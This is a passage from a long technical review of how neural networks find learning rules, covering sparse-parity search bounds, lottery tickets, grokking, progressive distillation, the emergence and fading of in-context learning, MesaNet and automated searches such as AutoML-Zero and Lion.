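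The parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so for any query whose values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. At most 100 parities can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more with it. If answers are accurate only to within 0.1, each query can test at most 100 of the 15.9 million sets, so covering them all takes about 159,000 queries. An accuracy of 0.01 raises the limit to 10,000 sets per query, but estimating an average that precisely takes about 100 times as many examples.

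This bound is a theorem about noisy averages. Ordinary training on a stream of examples is harder to analyse. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), researchers conjecture that common types of network need at least about nᵏ⁻¹ steps, but have proved this only under specific assumptions.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues found that real networks come close to the limit. They trained 15 network configurations on tasks with up to 30 bits, of which up to four determined the answer. Every configuration solved every task perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its random starts, for at least one learning rate. The number of steps needed grew roughly as the theory predicts, but more steeply on larger tasks. In most runs the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

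Several observations count against the idea that training guesses blindly until it happens on the answer, although a curve like that suggests it. Blind guessing would sometimes succeed very early, but none of a million runs of one task did. The random starting values largely determined when a run would succeed, while the random choice of examples made little difference. The time to succeed also depended on how many bits mattered, whereas a random walk through the parameters would take time exponential in n.

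Training instead amplifies a small signal slowly. If a neuron starts with the same weight on every input, its average gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter, by about n^(−(k−1)/2). For 50 bits, six of which matter, this is about one part in 17,700, ignoring constant factors. Noise hides the difference at any single step, but the difference accumulates, so the weights on the relevant bits gradually grow larger than the others. The loss barely moves in the meantime, because the network can't compute the parity until all six bits stand out. Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, much as Nanda and colleagues tracked the addition circuit before accuracy rose.

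Several of these networks had only k hidden neurons, the fewest that can represent the parity with the standard activation function, and one design had a single neuron with a wave-shaped activation. The smallest standard networks also succeeded, but only with at least 16 examples per step. These tasks therefore required a long search but not a large network.

### Width as parallel search

A larger network can make the search shorter or reduce the data it needs. Edelman and colleagues prove a lower bound that links four resources. If a network has r parameters, trains for T steps and estimates its gradients to within τ, its chance of success can exceed δ only if

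r × T ÷ τ² > δ × ½ × (number of possible sets).

The term 1/τ² is roughly the number of examples behind each gradient estimate. With 50 input bits, six of which matter, an even chance of success requires the left side to exceed about 4 million. The condition doesn't guarantee success when met, but it shows that a learner can trade network size, time, data and luck against one another.

To see how width helps, suppose each neuron starts connected to a random selection of the inputs. If the selection contains all six relevant bits, the neuron has fewer irrelevant bits to rule out, so it needs less data. The table shows this calculation for 50 bits, ignoring constant factors.

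| Inputs per neuron at the start | Chance that they include all six relevant bits | Examples needed, compared with 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Certain | The same |
| 25 | 1 in 90 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1 in 76,000 | 1/3,125 |

A network of 1,000 neurons with 25 inputs each has about 11 lucky neurons, which can learn from a dataset too small for the others. A wider network makes more attempts at once. Edelman and colleagues tested this in about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. Classical learning theory would predict that wider networks do worse on small datasets, because they have more room to memorise.

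Extra width helps less when data are unlimited. Barak and colleagues gave their networks new examples at every step and found that, beyond a certain width, extra neurons hardly shortened training. Amplification has to happen step by step within each neuron, and adding more neurons doesn't speed it up in any of them.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, make the trade-off more exact. They measure width by counting only neurons that respond differently from one another, and show that width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about nᵏ⁻¹, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. Ten times the width therefore needs about a tenth of the examples. Representing a known parity takes only about k neurons, and that many can also find an unknown one if the gradients are precise enough. Their proof that the nᵏ⁻¹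 minimum can be reached uses a specially constructed update rule, so ordinary training may need more.

These results also complicate Branwen's suggestion that large networks work because their loss landscapes are smooth. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses the parity of all n bits in a tree-shaped network and proves that no false minimum of the type it studies blocks the way to the solution. But from one starting point, the loss falls at best in proportion to the n/2 power of the distance moved. With 50 bits, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by about 10⁻²⁵, which is far too little for training to detect, so the search has no usable direction even though the landscape is smooth and free of such traps.

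### Lottery tickets

The idea of lucky neurons comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), the hypothesis Branwen invoked. Frankle and Carbin called the small trainable subnetwork a winning ticket and predicted that it would need no more training steps than the full network. They found it as follows.

1. Save the large network's random starting values, then train it.
2. Delete the parameters closest to zero, typically 20 per cent of those that remain.
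3. Rewind the survivors to their saved starting values and train again.
4. Repeat until accuracy falls below that of the original network.

Each round keeps 80 per cent of the parameters, so 15 rounds leave about 3.5 per cent. A network with 266,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits kept its accuracy down to about this size. With 21 per cent left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. These results depended heavily on the starting values. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values, accuracy began to fall at 21 per cent of the original size.

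For a larger image network with 20 million parameters, new random starting values worked as well as the original ones until about 80 per cent of the parameters had been removed. Beyond that point the original values were essential, and with them the network could shrink to 1.5 per cent of its size. So part of the reduction didn't depend on lucky starting values, although the choice of which connections to keep still came from training the large network.

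The main limitation of lottery tickets as evidence about whether a large search is necessary is that the procedure identifies a winning ticket only after training, even though the ticket exists beforehand. Finding the smallest tickets took 15 or more full training runs. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that finding tickets in advance is still impractical. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) suggests why, at least in small models. Several places in the network look equally promising at the start, and training the full network strengthens some and discards others.

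In large networks, rewinding to the start is also unreliable. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), researchers get more stable tickets by rewinding to an early stage of training instead. The small network then benefits from some of the large network's training as well as its lucky initialization.

"Strong" tickets are a more extreme case because their parameters need no training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts how researchers found a subnetwork inside a large image network with random parameters that was as accurate as a smaller trained network. The researchers still had to search for it by choosing which connections to keep.

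Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient training works by finding winning tickets, which would explain why large networks are easier to train. They didn't test this conjecture. The parity results support it for one artificial task, but image networks may work differently. Deleting scattered parameters also makes a network smaller but not necessarily more efficient to run, since, as Frankle and Carbin acknowledged, standard hardware and software are poorly suited to such networks.

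### Small networks that find the rule directly

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime number, a task close to modular addition. For each size, they measured how long the network took to generalise and how long it took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information.

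Song and Ye explain grokking by comparing the time a network takes to memorise the table with the time it takes to find the rule. Larger networks memorise much faster, so they fit the table first and find the rule later. Smaller networks find the rule before they could have memorised the table, so they generalise without delay. Over ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began. But grokking began at sizes about 32 per cent smaller than the theory predicted, so the theory predicts the trend better than the exact size.

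They also extrapolated from their measurements and predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Some networks still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

The smallest successful networks are the most relevant to the hypothesis. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At a modulus of 113, half of the division table contains about 43,000 bits, so memorising it should take roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks to master the task were slightly smaller than that. They apparently learned the rule without room to memorise the table, so learning the rule does not require a large network that memorises first.

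Larger networks generalised in fewer passes through the data. In Song and Ye's fitted formula, the number of passes is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.11. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the passes by slightly more than half, but each pass takes about twice as much computation, so the estimated total falls by only 7 per cent. The formula is an approximate fit over a narrow range of primes, but it suggests that a small network can do much the same search over more passes.

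### Teaching a small network which bits matter

If someone has already trained a large network, a small one may be able to skip most of the search. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on parities of six bits out of 100, where the six can be chosen in about 1.19 billion ways. The large network, or teacher, had 50,000 hidden neurons, and the small one, or student, had 100.

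The teacher trained on one new example per step, and its accuracy rose between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. Its first layer has 5 million weights, so this training took at least 50 trillion multiplications. A program that tried every set of six bits would need only about 2.4 billion checks, because a wrong set fails after two examples on average. But whoever writes that program must know in advance that the answer is a parity of six bits, and the network started without that information.

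Panigrahi and colleagues then trained the student for a million steps on the outputs of a version of the teacher saved partway through training, before switching to the finished teacher. They tried versions from the beginning, middle and end of the teacher's rapid improvement. The student reached 100 per cent accuracy only with the middle version, saved at 10.2 million steps.

The unfinished teacher helps because of its mistakes. When it is halfway through its improvement, its answers are noticeably correlated with each of the six relevant bits, so the student can pick out the bits one by one. The original task offers no such partial credit, because a correct parity is uncorrelated with any single bit. A perfect teacher doesn't add any, since its answers only repeat the labels the student already has.

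In theory, the student needs about 2ᵏn² examples if it can learn from the unfinished teacher, and at least nᵏ⁻¹ if it has only the finished one. For this task, ignoring constants and the accuracy required, that is 640,000 examples versus 10 billion. However, the proof assumes large batches of examples, while the experiment used one at a time. Panigrahi and colleagues also made the teacher's outputs almost as definite as ordinary labels, so the student wasn't simply benefiting from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities, which is the usual explanation for why distillation works.

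They concluded that this help is available only from unfinished versions of the teacher. Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, showed that a student can still get it from the finished teacher's hidden layer, though not from its answers. The teacher's first-layer weights remain larger on the relevant bits. A student first trained to match random combinations of the teacher's hidden neurons learned the parity, while one trained only on the finished teacher's answers had still failed after 2 million examples.

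Finding the six bits took the most compute. Passing them on to the student took little, and the student needed less compute to run because it had 500 times fewer neurons. The rule itself was never large, since specifying which six of the 100 input bits matter takes only about 30 bits of information. A small network could probably have found the six bits alone, as Barak and colleagues' narrow networks did on easier tasks, but it would have needed far more training. The compute saved by using the student also depends on someone having already trained the teacher.

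### Whether natural tasks resemble parity

Theorists chose parity because it makes the search as hard as possible. Most natural tasks are easier. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence from Abbe and colleagues that training time depends on the largest number of new bits a network has to discover at once. If a label depends partly on one bit alone, partly on that bit combined with a second, and so on, the network can find the bits one at a time. In a parity of six bits, it has to find all six before its predictions improve.

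Some practical data may be partly parity-like. Edelman and colleagues tried their methods on 16 classification tasks with tabular data, where many columns are irrelevant and small changes in the others can matter a lot. Wider networks nearly always did better and sometimes beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for such data. Edelman and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained a teacher language model and a smaller student to fill in missing words in text from Wikipedia and books. The teacher's loss again had a phase of rapid improvement, and the student became more accurate when it learned from versions of the teacher saved from the middle of that phase onwards. But a language model gets partial credit almost from the start, because it can improve its guesses using the neighbouring words alone. The unfinished teacher helped a student that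 could already learn something, whereas the student in the parity experiment failed without it. Barak and colleagues left open how often natural tasks contain a step with no partial credit, and the language experiments don't measure this.

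## In-context learning: learning algorithms that form inside trained networks

The networks in the modular addition and parity experiments each learned one rule for one task. Training can also produce general learning algorithms, which have to work on tasks that the search never included. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Botvinick and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks with memory on families of related tasks. They then froze the parameters, and the networks still improved with practice on a new task from the same family. The slow search over parameters had produced a faster way of learning that ran entirely in the network's memory. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) lists this among several similar results going back to 2001. All of these networks need some feedback in their inputs,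 such as rewards or correct labels.

GPT-3's in-context learning was more surprising than that of earlier networks because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with those earlier networks, whose designers shuffled the labels between exercises so that memorising them was useless. But it is hard to tell what the search has found in a language model, because the training text is so varied that nobody can easily divide it into tasks or check whether a supposedly new task resembles something in it. Researchers have therefore turned to smaller networks whose training tasks they can count.

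### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

Kirsch and colleagues made thousands of different tasks from a single set of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose a random matrix, multiplied every image by it to mix up the pixels, and shuffled the ten labels. In one task, for example, every 3 might look like static and have the label 7, but the 3s would still resemble one another. A transformer received a sequence of up to 100 images from one task and had to predict each label before seeing it. The researchers then tested it on new tasks without changing its parameters.

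A network counted as learning only if its predictions improved as it saw more examples. With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them all and was accurate from the first image. With more, it used the first examples in a sequence to identify which training task they came from, so its predictions improved during the sequence, but only on training tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, it also improved on tasks it had never seen, including some made from pictures of clothing instead of digits.

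Beyond a certain size and number of tasks, the transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, so it had probably stopped storing them and started learning them in context. An ordinary network that saw one image at a time never made this change. The number of tasks it could fit rose in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it were storing them.

The table shows accuracy on the hundredth image for methods that Kirsch and colleagues trained or tuned only on digits. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

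| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | Network with built-in symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% | 68.5% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% | 54.7% |
| Colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% | 24.1% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% | 17.5% |

The transformer learned faster than gradient descent, although gradient descent made only one pass through the examples and might have done better with several. The learning algorithm it acquired is general in the sense that it transfers to unfamiliar kinds of image, but it is weak and does little better than guessing on photographs. Accuracy on photographs rose to about 45 per cent when a separate network, already trained on photographs, processed the images first.

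The network in the last column shows how much people can contribute, because Kirsch and Schmidhuber built in the assumption that the order of the inputs and labels doesn't matter. The transformer had to learn this from its training tasks and still came close to matching that network. People also contributed something important to the transformer by designing the random matrices and shuffled labels to make memorising difficult.

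Near the threshold, whether a run generalised depended on chance. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks and trained a smaller transformer 32 times at each number. Starting at about 6,000 tasks, some runs found the general algorithm, others only memorised, and very few fell in between. With enough tasks, every run generalised. The change was much smoother on the clothing images.

Training also went through a long period with little visible progress, as it did on sparse parity. In one experiment with 65,536 tasks, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Using the same assignment of labels in part of every batch removed the delay. This gave the network something easy to memorise first, and it still learned the general algorithm. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language also contains many easy sub-tasks of this kind, which would help explain how a language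 model gets started.

A network with frozen parameters has to use its memory to store what it learns from the examples. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures, those with equally large memories performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different. Transformers have an advantage because they keep a record of every example, so their memory grows with the input. An LSTM, an older type of network with a memory of fixed size, scored only 25 per cent on digits. A learning algorithm can therefore have a short description and few parameters but still need a lot of memory to run.

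### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression, for which they could calculate the best possible answers. In linear regression, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and the learner has to work out the weights. Each task was a list of eight weights, and the transformer saw up to 16 examples. The team varied the number of different lists used in training from a few to about a million.

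If the training set contains only 100 lists of weights, the best strategy during training is to memorise them, compare the examples with each one, and average the lists that fit well. This can work with very few examples, but it fails on lists outside the training set. For those, the best strategy is ridge regression, which finds weights that fit the examples while penalising large weights. It doesn't need to store any lists, and its formula fits on one line.

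With up to about 64 lists, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. To find where the change became permanent, the team trained networks on more examples of the same lists, which should favour memorising. The extra training did favour memorising up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Above that, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

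Lack of space is not an obvious explanation, because the table for 32,768 lists contains 262,144 numbers, while the transformer has about 1.6 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. Raventós and colleagues also considered whether the network had memorised the lists imprecisely, which would make it more flexible. They blurred the memorising strategy by the amount that worked best on new lists, and the transformer still outperformed it. The transformer's algorithm covers every possible list of eight weights, but only for linear relationships.

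The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled from 8 to 16 to 32. The number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially, so the transformer was clearly not relying on having seen a similar list. Weight decay lowered the threshold, just as it lowered the amount of data needed for grokking, but it made the predictions less accurate.

The eight-weight problem did not require a large network. A smaller transformer, with about 200,000 parameters going by its dimensions, changed strategy at between 2,048 and 4,096 lists. The larger one's threshold was much higher because its extra capacity let it keep memorising for longer. But matching ridge regression with 32 weights did require a bigger network, so harder problems may need a larger minimum size.

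### One step of gradient descent in one layer

The regression experiments compare answers, and different procedures can give nearly the same answers. Another approach is to ask what a transformer's components can compute. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) shows, in a short derivation, that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input.

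Suppose the examples have inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, and a linear model with weights w predicts w·x, the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Its squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient of this error is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size η, from the current weights. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so after one step the weights are η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

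η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention layer gives each example a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and gives the new input a query q. It compares the query with each key to set how much that key's value counts. Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn these comparisons into shares that add up to one. Linear attention skips this step, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are ηyᵢ and the query is x, this output equals the prediction above. The layer produces it without calculating a gradient or storing the weights w.

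For example, take the input (1, 0) with target 2 and the input (1, 1) with target 3. The weights (2, 1) fit both, so the right prediction for the new input (2, 1) is 5. The dot products of the new input with the two examples are 2 and 3. The layer multiplies each dot product by its example's target and adds the results to get 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13, then multiplies by a step size of 0.25 to predict 3.25. A second step of gradient descent, which would need another layer, brings the prediction to 4.375.

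### Whether real networks work this way

A construction shows only that suitable parameters exist, so training might find something else. There is good evidence, though, that small networks trained on linear regression learn gradient descent. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* reports that the trained networks' parameters matched the construction, apart from differences that don't change what the networks compute. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason for this by proving that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reports that trained networks with several layers improve on plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the error.

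The same paper points out that much of this research leaves out the training process, although one mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer showed that training leads to in-context learning of linear functions. Raventós and colleagues reviewed these constructions and similar ones by Akyürek and colleagues, and thought it would take more experiments to establish whether trained transformers match them.

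It is unproven that pretrained language models carry out an implicit form of fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) when they read examples. Some researchers argue that they do, because linear attention has the same mathematical form as gradient descent. But language models generally use softmax attention, have many layers, and learn from text that doesn't consist of pairs of inputs and targets, so the resemblance is weak evidence about what they compute.

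Researchers have also found a simpler mechanism in trained transformers, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever came after it. An induction head can label a picture correctly if a matching picture appeared earlier with its label. This copying involves no regression, so in-context learning in a language model may be a collection of different procedures, some much less general than gradient descent.

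### Building the algorithm into a layer

If training does produce a learning algorithm, engineers might be able to replace it with a more efficient version. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposed that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence build a small linear model of that sequence and improve it as each item arrives. The paper calls this mesa-optimisation, meaning optimisation that a trained network performs although nobody programmed it to. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues then trained language models with a layer that performs this kind of optimisation explicitly.

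This Mesa layer finds the best linear model for everything in the input so far, instead of taking one step towards it. It keeps two running totals, one of targets multiplied by inputs and one of inputs multiplied by inputs. In the example above, these are

G = (5, 3) and H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],

where the inner brackets are the rows of H. Multiplying G by the inverse of H gives the weights (2, 1), and so the correct prediction of 5. The actual layer adds a penalty on large weights, which makes this a form of ridge regression, and gradually forgets old items. It never calculates the inverse directly. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the answer in repeated steps.

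The Mesa layer needs less computation than standard attention only on longer texts. In standard attention, the computation and memory needed for each new word grow with the length of the text, whereas in the Mesa layer they don't. But each step of the Mesa layer's solver takes about as much computation as a whole layer of the simplest linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues trained their models with 30 steps. Based on the size of the keys, and counting only the main multiplications, 30 steps take about as much computation as standard attention over 1,900 earlier words or word-pieces. Stopping the solver once its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine steps with no loss of performance, but von Oswald and colleagues still call the extra computation the biggest shortcoming of their design.

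The team gave all the models in the comparison the same number of parameters, so that number didn't fall. At a billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text about as well as a standard transformer on average, doing better early in a text and worse later on. It was worse at recalling details from its input, scoring 42 per cent on a group of tests against the transformer's 52. On word-unscrambling puzzles, after seeing 100 examples, it scored 10 per cent against the transformer's 7.

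MesaNet provides only limited support for the reduction claim, because its algorithm was not new. Least squares dates from the early nineteenth century and the conjugate gradient method from the 1950s. Studying trained networks suggested where to use them, but von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that training discovers only the problems that the layers solve, while people supply the method. They also trained the new models from scratch rather than compressing an existing network. MesaNet does show that a built-in learning algorithm can do much of what standard attention does, with computational requirements that don't grow with the length of the text.

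### In-context learning can fade

In the ungrokking experiments, networks lost a general rule after researchers cut their training data. In 2023, Singh and colleagues showed that in-context learning can disappear even when the training data stay the same. They trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each class kept the same label throughout training, and every input included labelled examples of the class the network had to identify. The network could therefore either read the label from its input or memorise all 1,600. To test only whether it could read labels from the input, the researchers replaced them with 0 and 1 at random, which made the memorised labels useless.

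The networks first learned to use the examples and later lost this ability, while their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million. Making the networks deeper didn't prevent the decline. Using more classes slowed it, probably because each class then appeared less often and was harder to memorise. A penalty on large parameters seemed to stop it altogether. Panwar et al. (2023), in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, found the same pattern on mathematical functions, where a transformer first generalised to all the tasks and later lost this ability as it fitted the training tasks.

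Singh and colleagues describe the change as the opposite of grokking. It also matters for attempts to make models cheaper to run. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for its size, because the extra training cost is worth it if the model will be used heavily. They assume that any ability the model acquires will last as long as its loss keeps falling, but this assumption was wrong in these experiments.

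Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades. They used two-layer transformers, which saw two labelled characters and then had to label a third. The final strategy combined memorisation with use of the input. The network had memorised each character's label, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the input. It ignored which character that label was attached to, so when the researchers swapped the two labels, it still gave the memorised answer.

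The old and new strategies share most of their mechanism. In both, the second layer finds a label in the input and copies it to the output. During in-context learning, the first layer connects each label to the character before it, and this connection disappears as the new strategy takes over. The researchers confirmed that the strategies share the second layer by replacing it at earlier points in training with its final version. Once in-context learning had appeared, the replacement hardly changed the network's behaviour.

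The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve, the networks made little progress for a long time. When the researchers supplied the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training, the ability appeared quickly. In this case, the search found the more general algorithm more easily because it was also building a less general one. A small change to the data made in-context learning last. When the input contained an exact copy of the picture to be labelled, instead of another drawing of the same character, in-context learning no longer had a disadvantage in accuracy and did not fade. This also worked in the larger 12-layer networks.

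### Predicting which strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a formula for when a network will generalise and when it will memorise. They trained transformers on linear regression, a classification task and a task of estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In each, they treated the network's output as a weighted average of the best memorising strategy and the best general one. The weights depend on how well each strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. The log of the odds in favour of memorising is

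γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C.

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the average training loss is with memorising. C is the extra complexity of memorising, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data for each strategy with ordinary file-compression programs. The constants α and γ describe how quickly the network learns from evidence, and the constant β affects how heavily C counts against memorising.

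Early in training, N is small and C dominates, which favours the simpler, general strategy. As training continues, the first term grows, and memorising can take over once the two terms are equal, at N = (C ÷ γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling C while ΔL stayed the same would make in-context learning last four times as long. Having more training tasks raises C, because there is a longer table to memorise, and tends to reduce the advantage of memorising. The formula therefore predicts that the time before fading grows faster than the number of tasks, and the urn experiments confirmed this.

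This also suggests why the order is reversed in modular addition. There, the table and the rule both fit the training data perfectly, so extra training gives the table no advantage. In regression, memorising fits the training tasks better, and that advantage accumulates as training continues.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to part of the data and could then predict the networks' outputs very closely, including under conditions left out of the fit. In regression, the formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. But these tasks have only two plausible strategies, and the tests covered only sequences from the training tasks. The team also accepts that compressed file length is a crude measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

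Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for up to two million steps and found that above the threshold it only got closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks in the urn experiment drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold may mark only the point beyond which in-context learning takes longer to fade than anyone has trained a network. In-context learning would then be permanent only if memorising had almost no advantage left. The difference matters less in practice if fading takes far longer than any realistic training run.

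Network size has opposite effects in these experiments. Kirsch and colleagues found that a transformer could learn unseen tasks only if it was large enough. But when Wurgaft and colleagues widened their networks, the penalty on complexity shrank and the networks memorised more. A larger network may therefore be better able to develop a general learning algorithm, but also more likely to replace it with memorisation unless the variety of its training tasks grows as well.

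## Learning rules found by automated search

The learning algorithms described so far formed inside networks as a by-product of training. Researchers can also search for a learning algorithm directly, by scoring candidate rules on how well they train a model. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that humans had invented, understood and programmed every learning algorithm his readers had heard of, and that automated search had discovered none of them. He expected artificial general intelligence to be a learning algorithm, so he presumed that people would invent it too.

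Commenters on Byrnes's essay disagreed with him. One pointed to several searches, including one by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a system learns from the change between its successive predictions. Byrnes replied that this search had filled in one formula inside what were probably thousands of lines of human-written code. He calculated that the formula held at most 104 bits, and noted that the researchers had designed their search language so that it could express existing algorithms. He thought such searches were slow and supplied few bits, which made them good for choosing settings within a human-designed family of algorithms but not for "the bulk of the real design work".

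Another commenter pointed to GPT-3's in-context learning, which nobody had designed. Byrnes did not count it, because he doubted that a network could build up a large body of new knowledge without changing its parameters. Part of this dispute is about whether in-context learning counts as a learning algorithm. If it does, the objection was already wrong in 2021. If only rules for changing parameters count, the evidence has to come from searches for such rules.

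The two sides also disagreed about how efficiently a learned algorithm would run, though neither had measured it. Byrnes suspected that a network that had to learn tree search from scratch would run it orders of magnitude less efficiently than purpose-written code would. A commenter expected the overhead to be well below tenfold on a suitable architecture.

### Evolution from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to give a search as little human knowledge as possible in *AutoML-Zero*. Each candidate was a program with three parts: one to set up a memory, one to make predictions, and one to change the memory after seeing the right answer. The researchers let the programs use 65 mathematical operations of the kind taught by the end of high school, and deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

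The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it removed the oldest program, picked a few others at random, and copied the most accurate of these with a random change, such as an extra instruction. Only about one random program in 10 million matched a hand-written method at fitting a straight-line relationship, even with the search space reduced to make the task easier. For harder tasks the figure could be one in 10¹². This evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line task, and its advantage grew with difficulty.

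Real and colleagues then created tasks whose answers came from small networks with random weights. Searching on a single task produced a program with that network's weights written into the code. Searching on 100 tasks, each with different weights, produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter contributes to the error. Variety made memorising useless, as it did for the transformers of Kirsch and colleagues. But the researchers had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, which made backpropagation much easier to find.

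They removed this restriction for a larger experiment, in which programs learned to tell apart two classes of image, using small photographs and handwritten digits. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. The table shows the best program's performance on full-sized versions of such tasks, including tasks from three image collections that were not used in the search.

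| Test images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Reduced ImageNet photographs | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The comparison is fairer than most, because Real and colleagues used as much computation to tune the two hand-designed methods as to find and tune the evolved one. But the baselines are weak by modern standards, and the search space could not express convolution, which most good image networks of the time relied on. One run used 10,000 processes for five days, or about 137 years on a single processor core.

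The winning program added noise to its input, multiplied two noisy copies of the image together through a matrix of weights, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length, and made predictions with the sum of its weights from every training step. Researchers already knew of similar techniques. In a blog post also titled *AutoML-Zero*, Real and Liang (2020) acknowledged that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The technique closest to being new appeared in runs with ten classes of image instead of two. In 24 of 30 runs, the program set its learning rate (the size of its steps) from the average of its own weights. This never happened in 30 comparison runs, and Real and colleagues did not know why the technique was useful.

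The programs also needed work after the search. Software removed instructions that had no effect, and people then rearranged the code until they could read it. Some programs relied on coincidences, such as a product of two stored quantities that happened to equal a good learning rate on the search tasks. A person had to notice this and substitute an adjustable constant before the program would work well on other tasks. The clean-up therefore shortened the algorithm, and the human edits also made it more general.

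### Lion

Lion is the clearest example of a search followed by a reduction. It is an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. The usual choice is Adam, which people designed in 2014, or its variant AdamW, which handles weight decay separately. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimiser with a method similar to AutoML-Zero's. They gave the search much more help than AutoML-Zero had, starting every program in the population as a copy of AdamW and supplying the gradients.

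Each candidate trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. A single search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only about a tenth of them, because software skipped programs equivalent to earlier ones. The full set of searches took about 3,000 TPU-days, or eight years on one chip. Chen and colleagues also sampled more than 2 million programs at random, but the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Tuning only AdamW's constants, with four times the computation of a search, did not match the evolved programs either, so the improvement came from changes to the structure of the rule.

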